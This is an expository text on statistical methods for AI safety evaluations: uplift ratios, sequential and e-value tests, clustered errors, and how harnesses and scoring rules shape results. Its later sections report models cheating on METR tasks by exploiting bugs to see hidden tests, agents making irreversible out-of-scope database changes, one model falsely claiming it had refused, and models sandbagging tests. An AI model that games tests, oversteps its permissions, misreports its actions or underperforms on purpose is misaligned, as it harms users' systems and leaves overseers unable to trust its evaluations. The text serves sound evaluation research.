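*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for uplift trials. It measures uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it, so 1 means no uplift. It also recommends a third condition in which the AI works alone. Zhang's results show why this is useful. Chatbots working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a trial of novices may understate what a more skilled user could get from the same model.

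They base their statistical advice on the view that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want trials to have at least 95% power, at α = 0.05, to detect the smallest uplift of concern, such as a ratio of five or more. They recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons and reporting both raw and corrected p-values. They advise researchers to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test instead of claiming "no significant difference".

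This would be a great improvement on most trials so far, but a power of 95% with α = 0.05 makes the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a dangerous uplift both 5%. If missing a dangerous uplift is the worse error, as argued, its probability should be below 5%, or α should be higher.

Relaxing a correction for multiple comparisons makes it easier to find a risk when the null hypothesis is "no uplift", but in an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is "the uplift exceeds the margin", it makes it easier to declare the model safe. An evaluator who will claim safety only if every outcome passes needs no correction, as with the joint claims about several capabilities, but one who wants to make separate claims should keep the correction.

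The third difficulty is that the ratio depends on how success is measured, although Vaccaro and colleagues say it allows comparisons across studies with different measures. They give OpenAI's GPT-4 study a ratio of 1.15, presumably from average scores, while Marcus got a ratio of four from the same trial by counting the experts who passed a threshold on one task. On a ten-point scale, a fivefold uplift is impossible if people already average more than two without AI, so a margin of five would make any model look safe. The ratio is also infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning of a new capability, but in a small trial one lucky participant could produce an infinite ratio.

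A margin of five, as in the example, also requires a much smaller trial than a margin of two. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a one-sided test needs about 47 people per group to have 95% power against a fivefold uplift, and about 440 per group against a doubling. By this standard Hong's trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift, even though its authors call it underpowered. A developer who adopts a margin of five is in effect accepting a quadrupling of a novice's chances, and should have to defend that choice.

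Vaccaro and colleagues also list nine published uplift studies, most of them by AI developers. They could give no effect size for four of the nine, only "not significant". Four studies gave no sample size, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 study released its data. Two of Anthropic's early trials had eight and ten people per condition. With eight per condition, a one-sided t-test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

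Anthropic's later reports do give ratios. In one trial of a planning task, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as people without it, a significant difference. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high, which was not significant. These results don't show that Opus 4 helps more than Sonnet 4, because the tests compared each model with the internet, not with the other model. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a significant ratio of 2.1 in its own report and a non-significant 1.5 in the trial with Opus 4.

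The most recent trial in the list is from the November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5. On a virology task, the uplift ratios were 1.97 for Opus 4.5, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The list doesn't include sample sizes or significance tests for these ratios. A ratio of 1.97 might rule out a threefold uplift if the trial had 200 participants, but with ten it might be consistent with anything from no uplift to a fivefold one.

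## Deciding when to stop testing

The tests described so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of trials before starting. Many evaluators instead look at the results as they arrive and use them to decide when to stop. Ordinary p-values aren't adjusted for this, so the rate of false rejections rises above α.

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a model's success rate is below 5%. After every trial they recalculate the p-value, and they stop as soon as it is 0.05 or less. They stop at trial 59 if there have been no successes, at trial 93 if there has been one, and so on. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% should pass no more than 5% of the time, but its chance of having passed keeps growing:

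| Successes so far | Trial at which p falls to 0.05 | Chance that a 5% model has passed by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 93 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 124 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 153 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 181 | 11.7% |

The second row adds the chance of one success in the first 59 trials and none in the next 34, which is 59 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or about 2.6%. Later rows add less, but the total keeps climbing toward 100%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks the p-value continually is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Critics of a model can make the same mistake when they compare it with an older one. If the two models don't differ, checking an ordinary two-sided test at ten evenly spaced points will still show a difference about 19% of the time.

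Evaluators are tempted to stop early mainly because each trial may take hours of computing or an expert's time to grade. Zhou and colleagues report that practitioners often build sets of only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way when to stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how AI models read price charts, says that runs are "routinely stopped early" because of budget limits, interim results, or a provider withdrawing the model. Only stopping because of interim results causes the problem described here. Running out of money doesn't bias the p-value if the money would have run out at the same trial whatever the results were.

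A fixed release date is harmless for the same reason, as long as testing would end on that date whatever the results. But a deadline adds to the temptation to let the results decide when to stop. A team with a week left may stop early if the result is already reassuring and keep testing if it isn't.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that lets the evaluator check after every trial, called the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator names two success rates and keeps a running likelihood ratio between them. For a null rate of 5% and an alternative of 1%, the ratio starts at 1, and the evaluator multiplies it by

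0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.042 after each failure

0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 after each success

If the ratio reaches 20, the evaluator stops and claims that the rate is below 5%. If it falls to 1/20, they stop and give up on the claim.

If a model never succeeds, the ratio reaches 20 after 73 trials, because ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 72.6. Each success divides the ratio by five, which takes about 39 more failures to offset, so a model with one success needs 112 failures to pass instead of 73.

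A sequential test can take fewer trials than a fixed test, but the saving depends on the guarantees both must meet. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose stopping procedure is based on Wald's, claim "up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent", with the same guarantees. The fixed test needed only 59 straight failures, but it passes a model with a 1% success rate only 55% of the time. A fixed test that passes such a model at least 95% of the time has to allow four successes in 181 trials. Wald's test, with limits of 20 and 1/20, also passes it more than 95% of the time and takes about 115 trials on average, over a third fewer.

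The average saving depends on the true rate. If the model never succeeds, 73 trials replace 181, a saving of 60%. If the true rate is about 2.5%, the ratio drifts toward neither limit, and the test takes around 170 trials on average, with some runs taking several hundred. *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) notes that Wald's procedure is "open", meaning it could go on forever if the ratio stayed between the two limits. Later statisticians designed closed versions with a maximum number of trials. For ordinary tests of whether an effect exists, *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) finds that its version cuts sample sizes by 20% to 30% at the 5% level when there is no effect, and by more than half at the 0.5% level.

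An evaluator whose budget runs out before the ratio reaches either limit has an inconclusive result, but hasn't broken the test.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Wald's ratio stays valid under constant checking, and a gamble is the easiest way to see why. Chugg and colleagues describe a statistician who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, reinvesting everything after each result. The odds would be fair if the null hypothesis were true.

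If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the fair odds on a failure are 19 to 1, so someone who stakes $19 on a failure wins $1 if the model fails. Suppose the evaluator starts with $1 and stakes 80% of their money on a failure in every trial. Their money grows by 0.80/19, or 4.2%, when the model fails, and falls to a fifth when it succeeds. These are the multipliers in Wald's ratio, so the ratio equals the evaluator's capital in dollars.

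At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

so the evaluator can't expect to gain. At any true rate r, the average multiplier is 1.042 − 0.842r, which falls as r rises. It is 0.958 at a rate of 10%, for example. The evaluator therefore can't expect to make money at any rate of 5% or more. A non-negative score whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis is an e-value, so the ratio is an e-value for the whole hypothesis "the rate is at least 5%", not just for the rate of 5% that appears in the formula.

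It is also an e-process, which means that its average is still at most 1 when the evaluator chooses when to stop, provided they use only the results so far. Having an e-value for each sample size does not guarantee this. If the e-values for 50 trials, 51 trials and so on were designed separately, someone could cheat by stopping at the largest. Multiplying fair bets prevents this, because no rule for when to stop makes a fair game profitable on average.

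The limit on false rejections follows from that average. Suppose the evaluator tests a great many models, all with rates of 5% or more, and stops each test as soon as the capital reaches $20 or the trials run out. The final capital averages at most $1 per model. If more than one model in 20 had reached $20, those models alone would have pushed the average above $1. So at most 5% can reach it. In general,

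P(capital ever reaches 1/α, if the null hypothesis is true) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. With the 80% stake and a true rate of exactly 5%, an evaluator who continues indefinitely has about a 4.9% chance of reaching $20.

The same protection covers a decision to extend a finished study. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers tell their boss that the result is promising but inconclusive, and he agrees to pay for 30 more patients. Then he hears the p-value and cancels the extension. The trial ends at 50 patients as planned, but its p-value is no longer valid because a slightly different result would have led to a longer trial. It seems odd for evidence to depend on what a manager would have done, and usually nobody can find that out. With e-values, the researchers would multiply the first batch's value by the second's,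 or report the first value unchanged if there were no second batch.

### What the choice of bet changes

The evaluator could have staked some other share of their money. A stake of 60% gives the likelihood ratio for a 2% rate against 5%, and a stake of 20% gives the ratio for 4%. Staking everything corresponds to a rate of zero. All of these bets are fair at a rate of 5% and lose money on average above it, so each limits false claims to 5%. They differ greatly in how quickly they lead to a true claim:

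| Alternative rate (stake) | Straight failures needed to reach 20 | Average trials if the true rate is 1% | Average trials if the true rate is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (all) | 59 | 59 in 55% of runs, otherwise never | 59 in 9% of runs, otherwise never |
| 1% (80%) | 73 | about 120 | usually never |
| 2% (60%) | 97 | about 140 | usually never |
| 4% (20%) | 287 | about 370 | about 2,700 |

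The top row is the fixed 59-trial test in another form. An evaluator who bets everything on the model failing each trial reaches $20 sooner than any other bettor if the model never succeeds, but loses all the money the first time it does.

This partly settles the dispute over alternatives. A sceptic can check that a bet was fair using only the null hypothesis, without agreeing that 1% was a sensible rate to bet on. To that extent, defenders of single-hypothesis tests are right. But the table also supports their critics, because an evaluator who hasn't thought about the alternative may choose a bet that would almost never detect that the null hypothesis is false.

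An evaluator who is unsure which bet to choose can split the dollar equally between the four and add up the proceeds. The total is still an e-process, and it reaches $20 after 75 straight failures, only two more than the bet on 1% alone needs. An early success doesn't reduce the total to zero, since only a quarter of the money was on a rate of zero. The evaluator can also change the stake from trial to trial in response to earlier results, but can't run all four bets and report whichever won the most.

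Small e-values are harder to interpret. Someone who never bets will still have $1 however false the null hypothesis is, and someone who bets badly can lose everything. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's success rate is at least 5%, and the evaluator bets everything on failure in each trial. If the model succeeds once in 100 trials, the e-value is zero. But that result is about 12 times as likely at a 1% rate as at a 5% rate, and the fixed-sample p-value for the null hypothesis is 0.037. The e-value is zero because the evaluator bet on a success rate of exactly zero, which a single success rules out. It is no reason to believe that the rate is 5% or more.

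Chugg and colleagues accept a small e-value as evidence for the null hypothesis only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value against the alternative and the alternative is a believable hypothesis about the world. Wald's likelihood ratio, comparing a rate of 1% with a rate of 5%, can meet both conditions. Its reciprocal is a fair or losing bet at any true rate of 1% or less, so a ratio of 1/20 lets the evaluator reject those rates. The compression test doesn't meet the second condition.

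### Comparing measures of evidence

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 properties that statisticians of different schools have wanted from a measure of evidence, and checked p-values, likelihood ratios, Bayes factors and e-values against each. Some of the properties that matter most to an evaluator are:

| Property | P-value | Likelihood ratio (two exact hypotheses) | Bayes factor (prior chosen by the analyst) | E-value or e-process |
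| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives evidence against a single hypothesis | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Limits long-run false rejections | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles hypotheses that allow many rates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means the same at any sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settles on the true hypothesis as data accumulate | No | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| Never counts more heavily against a broad claim than a narrower one within it | No | Not applicable | No | Some do |
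| Remains meaningful if the data decide when to stop | No | Yes | Yes, but without a limit on false rejections | Some do |
| Doesn't depend on the analyst's choices | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

E-values do well here, and Chugg and colleagues conclude that they deserve serious consideration as a measure of evidence. The researchers also warn against reading the list as a scorecard. "Some do" means that at least one e-value has the property, and it can be a different e-value in each row. No single e-value has all 21 properties. Two of the researchers, Aaditya Ramdas and Peter Grünwald, also helped develop the modern theory of e-values, so they are hardly neutral judges.

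The table also cannot settle whether evidence needs a stated alternative, because Royall and Edwards would not have seen the "No" for likelihood ratios in the first row as a defect.

Chugg and colleagues first discuss the limitation that a problem can have many e-values, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how the analyst chose to bet. They reply that p-values and Bayes factors also involve choices, but concede that p-values have an advantage because most people who use them agree that the best test is the one with the most power. There is less agreement about how to choose the best e-value. The most common standard is to make the logarithm of the capital grow as fast as possible under the alternative. When the alternative covers many rates, there are several ways to extend this standard, and they lead to quite different bets.

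Chugg and colleagues also discuss a theorem that Allan Birnbaum published in 1962. It starts from two principles that many statisticians find plausible: a summary containing all the relevant information in the data carries all the evidence, and only the experiment actually performed matters. Birnbaum showed that together they imply the likelihood principle, under which two data sets with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence, whatever the stopping plan. P-values violate this principle. E-values are closely related to likelihood ratios, but using them doesn't commit someone to the principle, and Chugg and colleagues expect this to leave strict supporters of likelihood unsatisfied.

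For an evaluator, the more practical drawback is that e-values usually need more extreme data than p-values do. The formula 1/(2√p) converts a p-value to an e-value, but it gives only 2.2 at p = 0.05, and p has to fall to about 0.0006 before it gives 20. Chugg and colleagues advise designing the e-value for the problem instead of converting a p-value. Even then, the bet on 1% needs 73 straight failures, while the fixed test needs 59. Requiring 14 more failures is reasonable if the evaluator expects to look at the results early or extend the test, but wasteful if they will certainly run all the trials anyway.

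E-values give some protection to evaluators who change the significance level after seeing the data. An evaluator who planned to use α = 0.05 and then reports a striking result "at the 0.01 level" no longer has the p-value's error guarantee. An e-value still limits the expected loss from errors in that case.

### Uses in AI auditing

AI researchers have begun to use these methods to shorten evaluations. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a large benchmark without asking every question. In effect, they run a separate bet against each possible accuracy and keep the accuracies whose bets haven't reached 1/α. The remaining accuracies form a confidence sequence, a range that an evaluator can check after every question with at most an α chance that it ever excludes the true accuracy. They use records of older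 models' answers to help choose the next question and the bets. Poor predictions from these records widen the range but don't make it invalid. In their preliminary experiments, picking questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

Other researchers use betting to detect changes in a model's behaviour. A company may fine-tune a model after testing it, or a regulator may want to check that the model behind an API still behaves like the one it certified. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to the original model and the current one and score each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, and its predictions set the bet on the next batch. If the scores have the same distribution, the bets can't make money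 on average. The auditor doesn't have to say in advance how the behaviour might have changed, because the network learns an alternative from the data as they arrive.

Richter and colleagues tried this on three small open models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples the more a version had changed. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when nothing had changed. Like the margin in an equivalence test, a tolerance set by the auditor can limit the test to flagging differences larger than, say, those caused by a change in sampling settings. They acknowledge that the method isn't designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, which ordinary prompts might never trigger.

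When an automated auditor searches for many possible faults, its users also need to know how many of its findings are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on methods that use e-values to limit the expected share of reported findings that are false. It says that earlier work on adaptive testing and automated discovery hasn't systematically checked how reliable its findings are.

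Zhou and colleagues consider an auditor who chooses each test case based on earlier results, looking for a kind of input on which the model does badly. Their null hypothesis is that the model reaches a minimum accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. The auditor bets on wrong answers, using a ratio like Wald's, and may switch to another group at any time. In one experiment, the researchers gave a simulated model a weakness in chemistry, and an auditor who knew where the weakness was could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases. In another, the auditor had to find the weak points of a real system that extracts social information from medical notes, and learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate.

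To let a model pass, Zhou and colleagues test a different null hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a budget of m cases. They prove that any test that limits false passes to α can pass a sound model before case m at most α of the time. The auditor can therefore stop early after finding a fault but has to test all m cases before declaring that there isn't one. Wald's test can conclude early that there is no fault because it assumes a constant success rate, which makes early trials informative about later ones. An auditor who is still learning where to look, however, might find the fault on the next attempt.

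Passing also means little if the auditor is weak. In the simulations, auditors who followed plans fixed in advance often passed models with a real fault. Zhou and colleagues note that these results were mathematically correct, because the models had passed those audits, but that readers could easily mistake them for proof that the models were sound.

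## Checking the assumptions behind the numbers

Suppose a model tries to break into a practice network 59 times and never succeeds. The evaluator reports that its success rate is below 5%, with a p-value of 0.048, then learns that the network's login server crashed after the 29th attempt. The last 30 attempts would have failed whatever the model could do, and the first 29 alone give a p-value of 0.23. Faults can also raise a p-value. If the server works but the grader wrongly marks one failure as a success, the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.20, and the evaluator can't conclude that the success rate is below 5%, even though the model never broke in.

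Greenland and colleagues stressed that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once. The p-value here assumes that the attempts are independent, that they all have the same chance of success, that the grader scores them correctly, and that the model isn't sandbagging. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the usual tests and confidence intervals share the same assumptions, so reporting an interval instead doesn't remove them. Likelihood ratios and e-values depend on similar assumptions.

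### Attempts that resemble one another

Suppose the evaluator makes 60 attempts, ten on each of six practice networks. Some networks are easier than others, so a model that breaks into one of them once will probably do it again. Ten attempts on one network therefore provide less information than one attempt on each of ten networks.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how much alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if two attempts on the same network are no more alike than attempts on different networks, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With an average success rate of 5% and ρ = 0.1, one success on a network raises the chance that another attempt there succeeds from 5% to 14.5%. For groups of m attempts, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

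design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur applies this to safety benchmarks, which often contain many prompts written from a few templates. With groups of 10 similar prompts and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, the design effect is 3.4, and the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

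Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in a binomial formula gives only a rough answer. If all 60 of 60 attempts fail, the p-value against a success rate of "at least 5%" is 0.046, assuming the attempts are independent. If they are instead ten attempts on each of six networks, with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 32 and the binomial formula gives a p-value of 0.20. A beta-binomial model, which draws each network's success rate from a beta distribution, gives 0.12. Under that model, the evaluator would need to see no successes on nine networks, or 90 attempts, to claim that the average rate is below 5%.

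The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as a positive control's results on the same networks, because 60 failures with no successes can't show whether successes cluster. If ρ were 1, the 60 attempts would amount to six independent trials, one per network, and the p-value would be 0.74.

### Clustered standard errors and small samples

The social sciences have long had a way to correct for grouped data, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought it into AI evaluation. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. Miller's clustered version adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

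clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (score on question i − average) × (score on question j − average)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions within a group. If a model tends to get the questions in a group all right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, and hence the last column:

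| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (several questions on each passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths questions, each in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (several questions on each passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

MGSM's ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, so Kaur's illustrative 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. In *evalci*, a software library for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same question, but Miller's figure is for different questions about the same passage. Repeated sampling could have a larger or smaller effect.

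Miller's method needs a fairly large number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When the questions were grouped and data were scarce, neither ordinary nor clustered intervals were reliable.

Both methods do worst when every attempt has the same outcome. If all 40 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so both standard errors are zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Wilson's method, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, gives an interval from 0% to 8.8%. For grouped questions, they favour Bayesian methods because these make it easier to account for the groups.

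Other recent work takes the same approach with hierarchical models, in which each task has its own success rate and all the rates come from a common distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a beta-binomial model for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) develops intervals for evaluators who can run each task only a few times.

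These models pull estimates based on little data towards the average. Suppose the average success rate is 20%, and the common distribution carries as much weight as five attempts. A task with no successes in five attempts then gets an estimate of 10%, and a task with no successes in 50 attempts gets 1.8%. This usually improves the estimates overall, but a safety evaluator may care most about the exceptions. A dangerous task on which the model succeeded five times out of five would get an estimate of only 60%.

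Ignoring dependence can also make a real difference look like chance. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 50 of them correctly. A test that treats the two scores as independent gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. But the models probably get many of the same questions wrong. Suppose the first model got 14 questions right that the second got wrong, the second got 4 right that the first got wrong, and their results matched on the other 82. Only the 18 questions where they differed help show which model is better. If the models are equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 has a probability of about 0.03. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question.

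Readers often can't compare models question by question because developers publish only total scores. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions and, after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, found no significant difference between three of the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. With question-by-question data, some of those three differences might have been significant.

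### The unit of analysis

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported that it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. If each prompt counts as one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, so dividing four by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to Kaur, the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, but it does report that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. The responses to a prompt are therefore not independent.

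Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment because users receive responses, not prompts. That is right for a user who asks once. But an attacker who can ask the same question five times and keep the worst answer cares more about the rate per prompt, which Anthropic reported. The evaluator has to decide which of these users the claim is about before choosing whether to count responses or prompts.

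### What repeated runs can and can't reduce

Running each question several times is often the cheapest way to get more data. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) divides the uncertainty in the resulting score into two parts. For N questions, each run R times,

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / R) / N

Running the model more times on the same questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. Uncertainty also comes from the choice of questions, and only adding questions can reduce it. This second kind does not apply if the evaluator wants to know only how well the model does on these particular questions.

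Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model's chance of answering each one correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs of each question | Treating every run as independent | For questions of this kind | For these 100 questions only |
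| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who treats all 5,000 runs in the last row as independent will overestimate the score's precision as a measure of general skill by a factor of about four. No number of runs would bring the true standard error for questions of this kind below 2.9 points.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, until it always answers the same way, though this might seem simpler. On true-or-false questions like those in the example, a temperature of zero would turn a 51% chance of a right answer into a certain right answer and a 49% chance into a certain wrong one. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The evaluator would also be testing a setting that users may not have.

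### One-shot audits of agents

Repeated runs are essential for finding out whether a model sometimes does something harmful on a particular task, even though they do little to make an average more general. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, studied AI agents with write access to simulated company databases. In one task, an agent had to wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each and up to 32 times for the approval task, totaling 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted irreversible changes outside the task's scope as damage.

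All six model families did damage on the approval task, but no model did damage on any task in every run. An auditor who ran a task once could therefore easily see no damage from a model that sometimes did damage. In the development set, 13 model-task pairs produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average.

Khurdi had also set aside three models for a confirmatory test. Only five pairs produced damage there, in 12 of 16 runs, 10 of 16, 4 of 16, 12 of 32 and 4 of 32. The average chance of missing the damage in one run is

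(0.25 + 0.375 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.875) / 5 = 0.575

Khurdi planned to treat this figure as confirmation only if there were at least eight pairs. There were fewer, so Khurdi reports it as underpowered. Weighting the pairs by how many times each did damage would lower the figure to 0.494.

In an exploratory test, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no damage 84% of the time, and four runs would all show none about half the time. An auditor would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any damage. But the 95% interval for the true rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the auditor could need as few as 8 runs or as many as about 55.

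These figures probably understate how often one run would miss damage by the models tested, because Khurdi could include only pairs that did damage at least once. A pair with a damage rate of 2% would usually have shown no damage in 8 runs. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the study doesn't measure how common such damage is in ordinary use. No task failed every time, but zero cases in five damage-producing pairs is consistent with up to 45% of such pairs failing every time.

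The study shows a risk in some methods for reducing the number of runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes that evaluators stop repeating an item once the model behaves consistently on it, and use the remaining runs on harder items. This makes sense for estimating an average score, but an evaluator who stopped after four consistent runs would have about an even chance of missing the damage Opus 4.6 caused.

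### Set-ups and scoring rules

Sampling error is often small compared with the effect of the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and passes on its responses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for the model, published on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations.

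The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the model scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other, a gap of 36 points. If the lower score had come from only 25 independent games, each either won or lost, its 95% margin of error would have been about 19 points. With OpenAI's features, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found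 an effect in the same direction.

The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with its provider's tools. An evaluator claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs the strongest set-up that an attacker could plausibly use. An evaluator comparing two models needs the same set-up for both, or an equally good one for each. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the second score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

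The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs to find out about hidden tests. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
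| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval in the first row accounts for chance, assuming the rule is right, and it excludes both of the other estimates. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Its conclusion that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals was based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

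Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a defect. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits.

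How the evaluator counts cheating also affects a simple test of absence. Suppose a model makes 59 attempts, cheats in five of them and fails the rest. The p-value against a 5% threshold is 0.048 if the evaluator counts the cheating as failure, 0.06 if they discard those attempts, and 0.93 if they count it as success. The cautious choice for a claim of absence is to count the cheating as success, as OpenAI did when it counted refusals as correct answers in its biological tests. If the claim then fails, the evaluator can examine the five attempts individually.

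A grader may also check the wrong evidence, an error that more runs would not correct. In 12 of 16 runs in Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then said it had refused. Anyone grading only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe. The simulated environment's checks also missed 18 of the 20 damaging runs on this task by the three confirmatory models, because the checks examined only the parts of the database that the task mentioned.

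### Models that may be underperforming

All the tests of absence assume that a capable model would sometimes succeed. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, in which case its failures would not show that it lacks the capability.

Even a modest chance of this puts a limit on the evidence. Suppose a capable model would succeed 5% of the time if it tried, but there is a 10% chance that it deliberately fails every attempt. The probability of 59 failures is then

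0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95^59 ≈ 0.14

instead of 0.048. The clean result favours a model that can't do the task by about 7 to 1, compared with 20.6 to 1 if underperformance were impossible. Ten times as many attempts would raise this to only 10 to 1, and no number of attempts could raise it further, because a model that always fails on purpose looks the same as one that can't succeed. Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If all of a model's behaviour under test depends on one decision about how to behave when tested, combining several kinds of test can't provide more information than that decision lets through.

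A success remains good evidence of ability, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. Barnett and Thiergart say that additional training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability, but they think this fails for superhuman skills because nobody has examples to train on.

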